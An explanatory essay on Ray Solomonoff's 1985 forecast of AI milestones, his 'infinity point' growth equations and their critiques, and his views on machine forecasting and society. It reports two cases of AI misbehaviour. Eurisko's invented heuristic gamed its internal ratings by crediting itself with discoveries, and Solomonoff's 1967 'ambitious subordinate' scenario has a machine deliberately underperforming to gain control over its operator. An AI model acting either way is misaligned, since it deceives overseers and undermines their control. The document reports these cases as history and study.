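# Ray Solomonoff's 1985 forecast of an AI "infinity point" and its social effects

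## Solomonoff and the seven milestones

Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) was an American researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) who invented algorithmic probability, a mathematical theory of prediction. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), a five-page essay for the journal *Human Systems Management*, he divided the past and future of AI into seven milestones, labelled A to G, starting with a workshop he had attended in 1956 and ending with a machine many times as capable as the whole community of computer scientists. He estimated the time between milestones and gave two equations in which machine researchers speed up computing until the research community becomes infinitely large at a definite date, the "infinity point". He then asked how people could cope with so much new technology.

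Several of the milestones restate aims that Solomonoff had set himself thirty years earlier.

### From Dartmouth to Oxbridge Research

Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago, where he also discussed induction (predicting new cases from observed ones) with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. For most of the 1950s he held half-time jobs in the electronics industry, according to the obituary by Gács and Vitányi (2011), *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*. In the summer of 1956 he went to Dartmouth College in New Hampshire for the workshop that gave AI its name. It ran for about eight weeks, but most participants came for only a few days or weeks. In *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, his wife, Grace Solomonoff, used his notes to work out who was there. Only Solomonoff and two of the organisers, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky,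 stayed throughout.

At Dartmouth he wrote and circulated *An Inductive Inference Machine* (1956), a paper design for a machine that learns arithmetic from correctly worked examples. Each example is a small grid of symbols. In some, an equals sign precedes a row of binary digits, and the row below repeats those digits. In others, a different sign precedes the digits, and the row below shows each one flipped. The machine looks for small patterns that hold without exception, such as a 0 beneath a 1 when the second sign is used, and uses them to fill the blank squares in a new problem. It keeps the patterns that predict well, combines them into new candidates and tests those. A human teacher supplies a "training sequence", a series of examples that progresses from easy problems to harder ones.

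Solomonoff conceded that the machine as described could learn only the most elementary arithmetic. He expected more developed versions to prove theorems, answer simple questions in English and work on improving themselves. In his 1985 forecast, the use of English reappeared as Milestone D and self-improvement as Milestone C.

The workshop also gave him a lead towards his main discovery. He had asked McCarthy how to extend a long sequence of symbols that describes events in the world. According to Grace Solomonoff, McCarthy came back the next day and asked him to imagine opening a door in an old house and finding a computer printing exactly that sequence. Wouldn't he bet that the next symbol it printed would be right? On this view, any program that reproduces the data so far is a theory of the data, and the difficulty is deciding how far to trust each of the many programs that do so.

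Solomonoff published his answer, algorithmic probability, in a 1960 report and more fully in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964). Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it the results of coin flips as if they were a program. A particular program of *n* bits turns up with probability 2 to the power −*n*, so short programs are far likelier than long ones. The algorithmic probability of a string of symbols *x* is the chance that the output begins with *x*:

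$$P_M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-|s_i|}$$

Here *M* is the machine, the *s<sub>i</sub>* are the programs that make it print *x* (leaving out any that merely add bits to the end of another), and |*s<sub>i</sub>*| is the length of a program in bits. A million 1s in a row score high because a very short program prints them. A string with no regularity scores low because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. To predict the next symbol, one compares the score of *x* followed by 1 with the score of *x* followed by 0. Hutter, Legg and Vitányi (2007) note in *Algorithmic probability* that no computer can calculate these probabilities exactly, so anyone using them has to approximate.

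Solomonoff did this work at the Zator Company, a tiny research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, funded mainly by military contracts. In 1968 the US government stopped defence funding of civil research, and the firm foundered. Two years later he founded Oxbridge Research, also in Cambridge, of which he was the only member. Apart from visiting posts, he stayed there for the rest of his life. Gács and Vitányi remark that it is unusual for a major scientist to have no regular employer. He wrote the 1985 essay as an independent researcher, outside the laboratories and companies whose progress he was forecasting.

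### The field as he saw it in 1985

After Dartmouth, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver, which Solomonoff called a first attempt at a general theory of AI. They then turned to studying human problem solving. Meanwhile, other researchers developed expert systems, programs that rely on many facts about one narrow field, such as medical diagnosis or mineral prospecting. By 1985 expert systems were AI's commercial success, but Solomonoff thought this success was harming the field's future, because too few people already worked on general theory and industry was drawing many of the brightest graduate students away from it.

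Solomonoff had already made this complaint in his 1956 notes, which Grace Solomonoff quotes. He thought the others at Dartmouth spent too much effort on difficulties peculiar to one set of problems, and should instead have worked lightly on many problems to find what they had in common. But he also conceded that his colleagues might eventually arrive at a thinking machine by taking on more and more interesting special problems. He makes the same concession in the essay.

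Probability, the basis of his own approach, was also out of favour. In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), Grace Solomonoff describes a panel at the 1984 conference of the main American AI association at which every speaker except Judea Pearl dismissed probability as a misguided or inadequate way to represent uncertainty. Researchers who disagreed organised a workshop the next year, and Ray Solomonoff gave a paper there. His low opinion of the field's direction was therefore partly that of a researcher whose own programme had lost out, and this may also have influenced his view that the lack of a general theory was holding up everything else.

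### Milestones A to D

Milestone A is the Dartmouth workshop itself, so six of the seven lay in the future.

Milestone B is a general theory of problem solving. Solomonoff meant "problem solving" very broadly, to include whatever people would call creative or insightful if a human did it. He listed four things that such a theory would have to cover:

- learning, both from data and from the machine's own experience of solving problems
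- devising new concepts and testing them
- taking in information and storing it in a form that helps to solve problems
- running all of this on existing computers, or designing new ones that could.

Milestone C is a machine that can usefully work on its own improvement. Newell and Simon had tried and failed to get the General Problem Solver to improve its methods. The best recent attempt was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University. Eurisko used heuristics, rules of thumb about what to try next, and it explored and revised those rules as it did its other subjects. Solomonoff wrote that it had done well in several areas but that Lenat had not been able to get it to devise good heuristics for itself.

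Lenat's own account is milder. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) reports that the program designed the fleet that won a 1981 naval war-game tournament, and that about 500 hours of work on mathematics produced eleven valuable new heuristics, though no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which Solomonoff cited in its conference version, likewise describes learning heuristics as much harder than expected, with some successes only just beginning to appear. Solomonoff's verdict was therefore too sweeping. But the record supports him on the narrower matter of a program that rewrites its own workings, because every change Eurisko made to the code that controlled it caused bugs. One heuristic it invented rose almost to the top of its internal ratings by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a promising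 conjecture. Lenat had to protect a small core of code from changes by the rest of the program.

Milestone D is a computer that can read almost any English text and absorb most of the content in a form it can use on the problems it normally gets. This ability was attractive because electronic databases already held a mass of information, and a machine with useful access to it could improve very quickly.

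Solomonoff saw three routes to milestone D. Linguists studied the grammar and meaning of natural languages. AI researchers wrote programs that responded correctly to typed commands and questions, without much concern for whether the programs understood them in a linguist's sense. The third route was to teach a machine as one teaches a child, starting with very simple sentences and moving to harder ones once it had mastered those. He wanted to combine the three but considered only learning essential. The meaning of a word changes with its context in both large and subtle ways, and he did not believe that human programmers could write down all the changes without error. They would not have to if the machine learned how context controls meaning.

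### Why everything waited on B

Solomonoff called B the most critical bottleneck and gave it by far the widest range of dates, from 1 to 50 years after 1985, with 2 to 25 years much more likely. He thought C and D might follow in as little as five or ten years. He did not argue at length that they had to come after B, but the definitions make the dependence fairly clear. The abilities listed for B include devising and testing new concepts, without which a machine cannot do much to improve its methods, and storing what it reads in a useful form, without which it gains little from reading.

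Solomonoff considered whether the Japanese "fifth generation" project could skip milestone B by putting a large number of expert systems into one very large, very fast computer. He granted that this might produce something superficially like human-level ability. But expert systems imitate conscious reasoning, which an expert can explain to a programmer, while many of the more interesting human activities are mainly unconscious. If unconscious thought works like conscious thought and people are just less aware of it, the Japanese plan faces no obstacle. If it works differently, as he said many people suspected, adding more expert systems will run into serious limits. He offered no evidence for either view, though his case that B was unavoidable depends heavily on the second.

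He named some work that might lead to B: Lenat's programs, research by Bradshaw, Langley and Simon on how scientists discover laws, Minsky's picture of the mind as a society of small problem solvers, and his own work. *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, the paper he gave at the 1985 workshop, describes his approach. The system holds all its knowledge in a probability distribution, which gives the probability that each candidate answer will solve a given problem. If a candidate has probability *p* and takes time *t* to produce and test, it is best to try candidates in increasing order of *t*/*p*, so that quick and likely ones come first. Because the machine cannot know every *t* beforehand, it tests every candidate whose *t*/*p* is under a small limit, and if none works, it doubles the limit and starts again. Solomonoff proved that this method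 finds a correct answer in a total time of less than 2*t*/*p*, where *t* and *p* are that answer's time and probability.

After each success, the machine looks for a shorter description that covers both the new solution and what it knew before. The regularities it finds make similar solutions more probable next time. Finding the shorter description is itself a problem of the kind the system solves, so a sufficiently experienced machine could take over this job from its human operator, which would be a step towards milestone C.

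Solomonoff warned readers not to take the theorem as a solution to most of AI. Its guarantee is only as good as the knowledge in the distribution, which people must either supply or train the machine to acquire. He also wrote that very little of the system had been programmed, and that the only program written specifically for it compressed text. These limits partly explain why he allowed up to fifty years for milestone B even though he already had a candidate theory.

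### From one machine to a research community

The remaining milestones are levels of machine capacity. Milestone E is a machine with general problem-solving ability near a human's in the fields it was designed for, presumably mathematics, science and industrial applications. Milestone F is a machine with a capacity near that of the computer science community, and Milestone G is a machine with many times that capacity. Solomonoff expected E only a few years after C and D.

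In Solomonoff's forecast, the step from E to F requires no new discovery, only cheap copies of the E machine. He expected the first very intelligent machine to be expensive to train, but its owner could then train a second for very little by transferring the contents of the first machine's memory. Each new human scientist, by contrast, needs years of education. Once E existed, another artificial scientist would cost little more than its hardware, and he assumed that the cost of computing would keep halving about every four years. He estimated that several thousand creative people at most advance computer science, so ten thousand copies of the E machine would roughly match them. He thought building that many should take not much more than ten years, with the early copies helping to speed up the work. His equations gave about 11 more years to reach G.

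Solomonoff did not add up these intervals. The dates below are calculated from his figures, counting "a few years" as three. The likelier range uses his estimate of 2 to 25 years for B and leaves the later steps unchanged.

| Milestone | Interval he gave | Full range | Likelier range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Dartmouth workshop | already past | 1956 | 1956 |
| B: general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985 | 1986–2035 | 1987–2010 |
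| C: useful self-improvement; D: reading English | 5 to 10 years after B | 1991–2045 | 1992–2020 |
| E: near-human ability in some fields | a few years after C and D | 1994–2048 | 1995–2023 |
| F: capacity of the computer science community | about 10 years after E | 2004–2058 | 2005–2033 |
| G: many times that capacity | about 11 years after F | 2015–2069 | 2016–2044 |

The online transcription of the essay opens with a summary in which the transcriber puts G seven years later, between 2022 and 2076, by taking "a few years" to mean ten. The transcriber also mistakenly places B 1 to 50 years after Milestone A. Solomonoff was counting from the time of writing, and a count from 1956 would have put B no later than 2006.

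The later dates in each range are less firm than they appear, since Solomonoff introduced the gap before C and D with "as little as". He also estimated G separately from the price of hardware, which gives a single date. In the sequence of milestones, nearly all the uncertainty comes from B, which accounts for 49 of the 54 years between the earliest and latest dates for G. G follows B by only 29 to 34 years.

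## The equations behind the infinity point

Solomonoff used a small mathematical model to estimate that the last step, from Milestone F to Milestone G, would take about 11 years. In the model, researchers improve computers, and computers add to the number of researchers. In 1985, human researchers were halving computing costs every four years. Adding a machine community of equal size would double the number of researchers, so the next halving should take only two years. Cheaper computing would then allow for more machine researchers, and the following halving would take even less time.

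J. Storrs Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, explains why this leads to infinity. If progress comes as a series of problems of equal size, and solving each one doubles both the computing a dollar buys and the number of researchers, then each problem takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes four years, the times are 4, 2, 1, ½ and so on, which add up to eight years, so an endless series of doublings would take only eight years.

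Solomonoff's equations are more conservative than this. He assumes that falling prices do not speed up machines already bought, so the research community grows only as fast as people buy new ones.

### The two equations

The model has two quantities that change over time, *c* and *x*. The size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, is *c*, and the computing power that a dollar buys is *x*. Both equal 1 at the start. *R* is the yearly spending on machine researchers, in units such that *R* = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at starting prices. With *t* in years, the equations are:

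$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx$$

$$\frac{d(\ln x)}{dt} = Ac$$

In the upper equation, the community grows each year by the amount spent times what a dollar buys. In the lower one, the percentage rate at which computing improves is proportional to the number of researchers working on it. Solomonoff set the constant *A* to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733, so that a community that stayed at its starting size would double *x* every four years. The halving time of computing costs is therefore 4/*c* years.

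He gave the combined equation without the steps in between, which are short. The derivative of ln *x* is *dx*/*dt* divided by *x*, so the lower equation also reads *dx*/*dt* = *Acx*. Dividing the upper equation by this cancels the *x*:

$$\frac{dc}{dx} = \frac{R}{Ac}$$

Multiplying both sides by *c* and integrating from the starting point, where *c* and *x* are both 1, gives:

$$\frac{c^2 - 1}{2} = \frac{R}{A}(x - 1)$$

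Solving this for *Rx* and putting the result into the upper equation leaves an equation in *c* alone:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

The squared term produces the infinity. If a community grew in proportion to *c*, every doubling would take the same time, so infinitely many doublings would take forever. When it grows in proportion to *c*², a community twice as large grows four times as fast but has only twice as far to go to its next doubling. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many fit into a finite time. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, shows for a similar equation that any power above 1 leads to infinity at a definite date, while a power of exactly 1 gives exponential growth.

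At the start *c*² − 1 is zero, so only spending makes the community grow. With *R* = 0, the community would stay at its human size and computing costs would keep halving every four years. Any positive *R* lifts *c* above 1, after which the squared term comes to dominate the growth. Any positive level of spending therefore leads to the infinity point, and the amount affects only when it comes.

The equation has an exact solution. Writing *b* for 2*R*/*A* − 1, the time to the infinity point when *b* is positive is:

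$$T = \frac{2}{A\sqrt{b}}\arctan\sqrt{b}$$

When *b* is negative, the same formula holds with the hyperbolic function artanh in place of arctan and −*b* in place of *b*.

| Spending rate *R* | Time Solomonoff gave | Exact time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

His times in the online transcription are all slightly too long. He did not describe his method, but he may have calculated forward in small steps, which underestimates growth this steep. The differences are too small to affect his argument.

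Cutting spending a hundredfold lengthens the wait only from about 4.5 years to about 21. Below that level, the wait is mostly for computing prices to fall, so each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, the time computing takes to become ten times cheaper at the original rate.

### Reaching Milestone G

Solomonoff conceded that "infinity is a bit high" and required only a research community about 100 times its starting size, which he counted as Milestone G. In the exact solution with *R* = 0.1, *c* reaches 2 after about 5.3 years, 10 after 9.8 years and 100 after 10.9 years, about six weeks before the infinity point. The equations could fail completely in those last six weeks and still predict Milestone G correctly.

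Even before the infinity point, the equations would have to hold while computing costs fell very quickly. When *c* is 10, costs halve about every five months. When *c* is 100, they halve every two weeks, and a dollar buys about 8,700 times as much computing as at the start.

To date the infinity point, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, his equivalent of the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. If the cost of computing halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold in 40 years, and the same machines would cost $100 million in 2025. He took this as the starting point of the equations. Spending $10 million a year would then be a tenth of the price of a whole community, so *R* = 0.1, and the infinity point would come 11 years later, in about 2036.

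This date assumes that the software is ready by 2025, meaning that someone has already built a Milestone E machine, with near-human ability in some fields. His equations can also start in other years, with the same $10 million a year and the price of hardware at the time. If the software had been ready in 2005, the infinity point would have come only slightly earlier, in about 2033, because a machine community would still have cost about $3.2 billion. If it were not ready until 2045, the hardware would by then cost about $3 million, and the change would be much more sudden, with the infinity point following in less than three years.

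He also leaves it unclear whether the ten thousand machines exist at the starting point or are merely affordable. He wrote that "this 100 million would put us at *t* = 0", which suggests that someone has spent the money. In that case the human and machine communities together make *c* = 2 at the start, and the time to infinity falls from 11 years to about 8.4, which puts the infinity point in 2033. His figure of 11 years fits only a start with *c* = 1, before anyone has bought the machines. The same problem affects the interval between milestones F and G. The machine community already exists at Milestone F, so if the human researchers keep working beside it, 8.4 years is the more consistent figure.

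Solomonoff added two afterthoughts to the essay when it was too late to change the text. He thought that his price for brain-equivalent hardware might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10. At the old rate of progress, prices would take 6 to 13 years to fall by that much, which would move the infinity point to between 2042 and 2049. But he also thought that he had overestimated the size of machine needed to match the community of computer scientists, by at least the same factor and probably by much more. The price of a machine community is the price of one brain multiplied by the number of brains needed, so equal errors would cancel and leave the date at 2036. If the overestimate was larger, the date would be earlier.

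He thought the second correction was needed because human scientists cooperate badly. They communicate mainly in words, which carry little information, and have hardly any access to each other's non-verbal concepts. The parts of one large machine could all have rapid, detailed access to each other. He therefore expected a machine with *n* times the capacity to do much more than *n* times the science. In his equations it does exactly *n* times as much, and he did not revise them.

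### Bottlenecks and infinite resources

Solomonoff warned that an infinity like this one in science usually means the equations stop being valid as the infinity approaches. He thought the weak point was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. That fall had depended on a succession of radically new technologies: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then large-scale integrated circuits. He saw enough new technologies coming to keep it going for several more orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He wrote that for anything later "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

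Believing that Milestone G will be reached takes a good deal of faith. By Solomonoff's own figures, computing has to become a thousand times cheaper by 2025 and then about 8,700 times cheaper again before *c* reaches 100, a total drop of nearly seven orders of magnitude.

Hall thinks the model could break down in many other places. Faster computing is only one of the feedback loops by which technology improves, and most of the others depend on physical processes. Someone has to build the equipment that makes the chips, transport the raw materials and deliver the finished machines. If everything else sped up greatly, any one of these steps would become a bottleneck.

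This objection has force because the equations contain no delays. A discovery immediately lowers prices, and the money spent at the new price immediately adds researchers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) models self-improvement as a series of rounds that each take some time. He proves that capability can reach infinity by a definite date only if the rounds shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to be finite. If rounds have any minimum length, however short, only a limited number fit in before a given date, and each adds a finite amount. Ord considers it very unlikely that the time per round can come arbitrarily close to zero, and gives the development of new chip-making machinery as an example of a loop that takes decades. He expects growth to speed up for a while and then settle into a faster exponential.

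Such a minimum is easy to add to the model by not letting the halving time fall below a set length, however large the community is. The table shows the effect at *R* = 0.1.

| Shortest halving time allowed | Years until *c* = 100 |
|---|---|
| no limit (Solomonoff's equations) | 10.9 |
| 1 year | 13.7 |
| 2 years | 18.5 |
| 4 years (machine researchers bring no speed-up) | 29.7 |

Only the equations without a limit have an infinity point, but a minimum of one year delays Milestone G by less than three years. Even in the bottom row, where the machines don't speed up the fall in prices, steady buying at falling prices produces a community of 100 after about 30 years, in about 2055. The feedback loop therefore shortens the forecast by about 19 years, and bottlenecks of the kind Hall describes could remove some or all of that gain. The rest of the progress comes from the ordinary fall in prices,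 which has to continue in every row.

Hall also objects that the model uses up an infinite amount of physical resources in a finite time, because he reasons that each of its infinitely many rounds of progress requires a fixed outlay on machinery. This is true of the simple doubling argument, in which every round doubles the number of researchers at a fixed cost. But in Solomonoff's equations spending is fixed per year, so the total spent by the infinity point is *R* times *T*. In his dollar example, that is $10 million a year for 11 years, or $110 million. At a tenth of the rate, the total is only about $21 million, because more of the buying happens after prices have fallen.

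In the equations, the amount of computing that a dollar buys becomes infinite. If a dollar always pays for some minimum amount of material and energy, then a finite quantity of matter has to do an unlimited amount of computing, which is also impossible. Solomonoff had already pointed out this limit on falling costs, so it is not a separate objection. The equations leave out some expenses, such as electricity, repairs and the replacement of old machines. Including them would delay the infinity point but not remove it, as long as computing kept getting cheaper.

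### Diminishing returns to research

Solomonoff's equations also rest on the assumption that research never gets harder. A community of constant size keeps halving the cost of computing every four years, however many times it has already done so. Economists often make the same assumption about growth in general, and Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* One of their cases was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

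They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment, then divided the total by the wages of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have paid for. From 1971 to 2014 this number rose 18-fold, while chip density grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year. If the assumption had been right, 18 times as many researchers should have made density grow 18 times as fast. Instead, research productivity, the rate of progress per researcher, fell by about 6.8% a year. Under other ways of counting the industry's spending, productivity fell by a factor of between 8 and 26 over the whole period.

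To allow for this, one can replace the lower of Solomonoff's equations with:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Acx^{\varphi}$$

With φ = 1 this is his original model. A smaller φ means that each percentage gain in computing takes more work than the last. Dividing one equation by the other as before shows that, for large *x*, *c* grows in proportion to *x* to the power 1 − φ/2. Since *dx*/*dt* is proportional to *c* times *x* to the power φ, *dx*/*dt* grows as *x* to the power 1 + φ/2. The model reaches infinity in a finite time only if that power is above 1, which requires φ to be above 0. At φ = 0 the growth is exponential, and below 0 it is slower than exponential.

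Bloom and colleagues measure diminishing returns by β, which equals 1 − φ. For Moore's law they divide the 7% yearly fall in research productivity by the 35% yearly growth in density and get β = 0.2, so φ is 0.8. The infinity point would have disappeared only if research productivity had fallen about five times as fast, by some 35% a year. With φ = 0.8 and *R* = 0.1, *c* reaches 100 after about 14.0 years and infinity after about 14.6, compared with 10.9 and 11.0 in the original. Diminishing returns of the size measured for chips therefore delay Milestone G by about three years.

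Diminishing returns matter more for the forty years before the starting point. Solomonoff expected the cost of computing to keep halving every four years until 2025, a roughly 1,000-fold drop, and his equations imply that a community of constant size could achieve this. With diminishing returns of β = 0.2, a community that stayed at its 1985 size would have made computing only about 77 times cheaper by 2025, and would not have reached a factor of 1,000 until the 2070s. Keeping up the steady trend would therefore have required a growing number of researchers.

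Researchers who work at the same time also duplicate some of each other's work, so their efforts don't add up perfectly. Economists allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power λ, usually no greater than 1. The equations then still reach infinity if λ is greater than β, the same condition that follows from the more recent model of AI research that Ord discusses. The β inferred from the chip data is about a fifth of λ, so the data meet this condition for any positive λ. Solomonoff's afterthought about communication inside a single machine amounts to a λ above 1, which would make the infinity point arrive sooner.

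However, the estimate of β comes from one industry over 43 years, and chips are the most favourable case that Bloom and colleagues report among those with clearly falling research productivity. They find a β of about 3.4 for the American economy as a whole, well above the threshold. If the technologies that follow today's chips are as hard to improve as the rest of the economy, more machine researchers would still speed up progress for a time, but growth would not lead to an infinity point.

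## What Solomonoff expected intelligent machines to do to society

After presenting his equations, Solomonoff asked how people would cope with a research community a hundred times as large as the one they had. He had been thinking about the effects of intelligent machines since he was a student.

### Early warnings

At the University of Chicago in about 1950, Ray Solomonoff called for a conference of scientists on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Grace Solomonoff reports that nobody responded. In an earlier account, *Events Foreseen* (2020), she wrote that he had tried to gather scientists interested in thinking machines, but she didn't mention dangers. She met him in 1969, so neither account is first-hand. The concern fits his interests at the time, since he was president of the university's science fiction club,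 which showed films about both the promise and the danger of new technology.

Solomonoff published a warning about AI in 1967, in a technical report that was mostly about his theories of prediction. He felt that AI would be "a sudden occurrence", and he wanted many intelligent people to think hard about its problems before they arose (quoted in Dowe 2013, *Algorithmic Probability and Friends*). One section of the report, "The Problem of the Ambitious Subordinate", compared supervising a very intelligent machine with managing an ambitious employee. By Dowe's summary, such a machine might deliberately perform below its ability to gain control over its operator. The report's abstract, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, mentions a remedy for the machines' case but doesn't describe it.

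### A century of inventions in one year

In 1985 Solomonoff expected very intelligent machines to take in pictures, radar, sound, radio and telephone signals at great speed. This would help with weather forecasting and running huge projects, such as space programmes or supplying food and shelter to billions of people. He worried about how quickly a much larger research community would produce new technology.

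Solomonoff listed nine advances from the previous hundred years: cars, aeroplanes, spaceflight, lasers, computers, nuclear power, the hydrogen bomb, relativity and quantum mechanics. He thought a person might need years to come to terms with just one. He asked readers to imagine all nine arriving in a single year, and wrote that people should expect "future shock" on this scale. The American writer Alvin Toffler had popularized the term in 1970 for the distress people feel when too much changes too quickly.

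The comparison is loose. The hundredfold growth in Solomonoff's equations was in computer science, while his list came mostly from physics and engineering, and he did not address the difference. Doing a century's work in one year also requires a community that stays at a hundred times its starting size all year. In the equations with *R* = 0.1, the community is only about ten times its starting size a year before it reaches Milestone G, and during that year it does about as much work as the original community would do in 26 years. But far fewer scientists were working in 1900 than in 1985, so a century of research at the 1985 rate should produce more than his list, unless discoveries have become harder to make. These problems weaken the argument only slightly, because 26 years of inventions in one year would still be far more than any society has had to absorb.

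New technologies had usually spread slowly enough for people to adjust both the technology and their way of life. Even so, Solomonoff thought people had sometimes used them very badly. His example was nuclear energy, which people had had many years to learn how best to use. Nuclear weapons had been expensive and hard to control, and in his view they had brought neither military success nor security. Nuclear power in the United States had cost much more than expected.

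His verdict on the weapons is open to dispute, since many strategists credit them with preventing a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. If people handled nuclear energy badly with decades to adapt, they would presumably do worse with one year. But Solomonoff suspected that the problems were very difficult, in which case extra time would not have helped much but better reasoning might have. This may be why he asked whether the machines could help people cope, rather than proposing to slow them down.

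### Help from the machines

Solomonoff thought intelligent machines could help people by explaining each new technology in terms they could follow. He expected the general theory of problem solving, Milestone B, to reveal a great deal about the human mind, which should make the machines better at explaining. If a technology proved impossible to explain, he thought people would be foolish to use it.

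This rule is stricter than normal practice. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. The rule would also slow the adoption of new technology. If each of the nine items on Solomonoff's list takes even two years to learn, one person needs eighteen years to learn what the machines would produce in one year. Specialists could divide the work, but new technology could still come into use only as fast as people learned about it. A company or an army that ignored the rule would get ahead of those that kept it. People would also find it hard to check an explanation from a machine that understood the subject far better than they did.

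Solomonoff, who spent his career working on prediction, also thought very intelligent machines could predict the results of social action. He believed people had usually been guided more by what they wanted than by the likely results of their actions.

Solomonoff named five limits on such predictions. Two apply to every forecast about the real world: the forecaster may not have found the best model, and has limited computing power. However long the forecaster has searched, a little more searching might turn up a much better model. Solomonoff expected far better models and more computing power at Milestone G, but he did not think they would remove these limits. In his 1985 workshop paper, which Dowe quotes, he also questioned some scientists' confidence in their estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure in nuclear reactors, defence systems and safety rules for genetic engineering.

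People can also bias a prediction by feeding the machine selected data until it gives the answer they want. Solomonoff thought this would matter less if the machine had its own access to all available information, but that a person could still unintentionally ask a question that forces a misleading answer. For example, someone who asks only how many jobs a new factory will create will not hear about the jobs it destroys elsewhere.

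Quantum mechanics also limits prediction. Solomonoff thought this limit was somewhat similar to the effect of publishing a forecast, presumably because measuring a particle disturbs it, much as a published forecast affects the people it describes. He considered the effect of publication very important for social questions.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a machine forecasts what share of a country's population will catch a new virus. The share will be 45% without a vaccination campaign and 10% with one. The health ministry runs the campaign only if the published forecast is 30% or more. If the machine publishes a forecast of 30% or more, the ministry acts and 10% catch the virus. If it publishes a lower forecast, the ministry does nothing and 45% catch it. So no public forecast can be right, even if the machine knows exactly how everyone will behave, though a secret forecast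 of 45% would be.

Solomonoff wrote that when a prediction defeats itself in this way, there may be no correct public prediction. He did not mention that economists had studied the question thirty years earlier. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved that a correct public forecast exists if people's reactions are continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. Herbert Simon, co-creator of the General Problem Solver, reached the same conclusion about election forecasts in the same year.

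To see how this works, suppose the ministry matches the size of its campaign to the forecast. Every 10 points in the forecast now save 5% of the population from infection, until a forecast of 70% brings the full campaign. For a forecast of *f* per cent, up to 70, the percentage who fall ill is:

$$g(f) = 45 - \frac{f}{2}$$

The forecast is correct if *g*(*f*) = *f*, which gives *f* = 30. The machine publishes 30%, the ministry runs a medium-sized campaign, and 30% fall ill.

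The general proof is short when the forecast is a single percentage. The result cannot be below 0% or above 100%, so a forecast of 0% is either right or too low, and a forecast of 100% is either right or too high. If the result never jumps as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, some forecast in that range must be right. Both 1954 proofs used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to several quantities at once. The theorem does not cover the ministry that acts only when the forecast is 30% or more, because the result jumps from 45% to 10% at that point and never equals the forecast.

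Solomonoff's claim therefore requires that a small change in a forecast can cause an abrupt change in how people react. Large crowds tend to react more smoothly, because some people need more persuading than others and a slightly higher forecast changes only a few minds. Abrupt changes are more likely when one government or one general makes a yes-or-no decision, or when many people watch for the same signal. Many of the decisions for which people would most want a forecast are of these kinds.

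Even when a correct forecast exists, the machine has to know how people will react to find it. If the same situation recurs, it can learn by trial and error. Suppose it forecasts that 45% of people will fall ill one year, and 22.5% do. If it forecasts 22.5% the next year, about 34% fall ill, and the error keeps halving as long as it publishes the previous year's result. If people reacted more strongly, the errors could grow instead. If many new technologies arrived quickly, few situations would recur often enough for the machine to learn this way.

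*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) identifies a further difficulty. In a model economy whose members trade under uncertainty, even one that is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. This supports Solomonoff's claim but also creates a conflict within his plan. He wanted the machines to have all available information so that people could not bias them, but in Jordan's model a forecaster with broad information may have no correct forecast to publish.

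A simpler way to avoid self-defeating forecasts is to forecast the result of each option. A forecast of "10% with a campaign, 45% without" stays true whatever the ministry decides. Solomonoff wanted predictions of the results of social action, which can take this form. Self-defeating forecasts are therefore a smaller obstacle to his plan than he suggested. This approach helps less when the outcome depends on many people's guesses about one another.

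### Choosing between true forecasts

Suppose a bank has 1,000 depositors and enough cash to repay 400 of them at once. If people expect the bank to run out of cash, 900 will try to withdraw their money. Otherwise only 100 will, for everyday reasons. A public forecast of either 100 or 900 withdrawals would therefore come true, so the forecaster could determine whether the bank survives by choosing which one to publish.

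Solomonoff gave the example of two predictions, one that many people would be hurt and one that nobody would be. He proposed giving the machine "ethical guidelines" for choosing between them, or having a human intermediary decide which to publish.

In the bank example, almost any guidelines would do, because hardly anyone gains from a collapse. In other cases, people's interests conflict. Suppose the firms in an industry want to be near each other, so they will gather in whichever of two cities the machine predicts. Either forecast would come true, and the residents of each city would want the machine to predict their own. Guidelines for choosing between the forecasts would amount to a policy on who should gain, and Solomonoff did not suggest what the guidelines should contain or who should write them.

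Using a human intermediary would leave the decision to a person, but it would also give that person a great deal of hidden power. The public would see only a forecast that came true. Since the other forecast would also have come true if published, a perfect record would be no evidence that the intermediary had chosen fairly. The intermediary would also depend on the machine for the list of possible forecasts. Publishing the whole list would reveal the choice, but it would also tell the depositors that a run on the bank was possible, which might start one.

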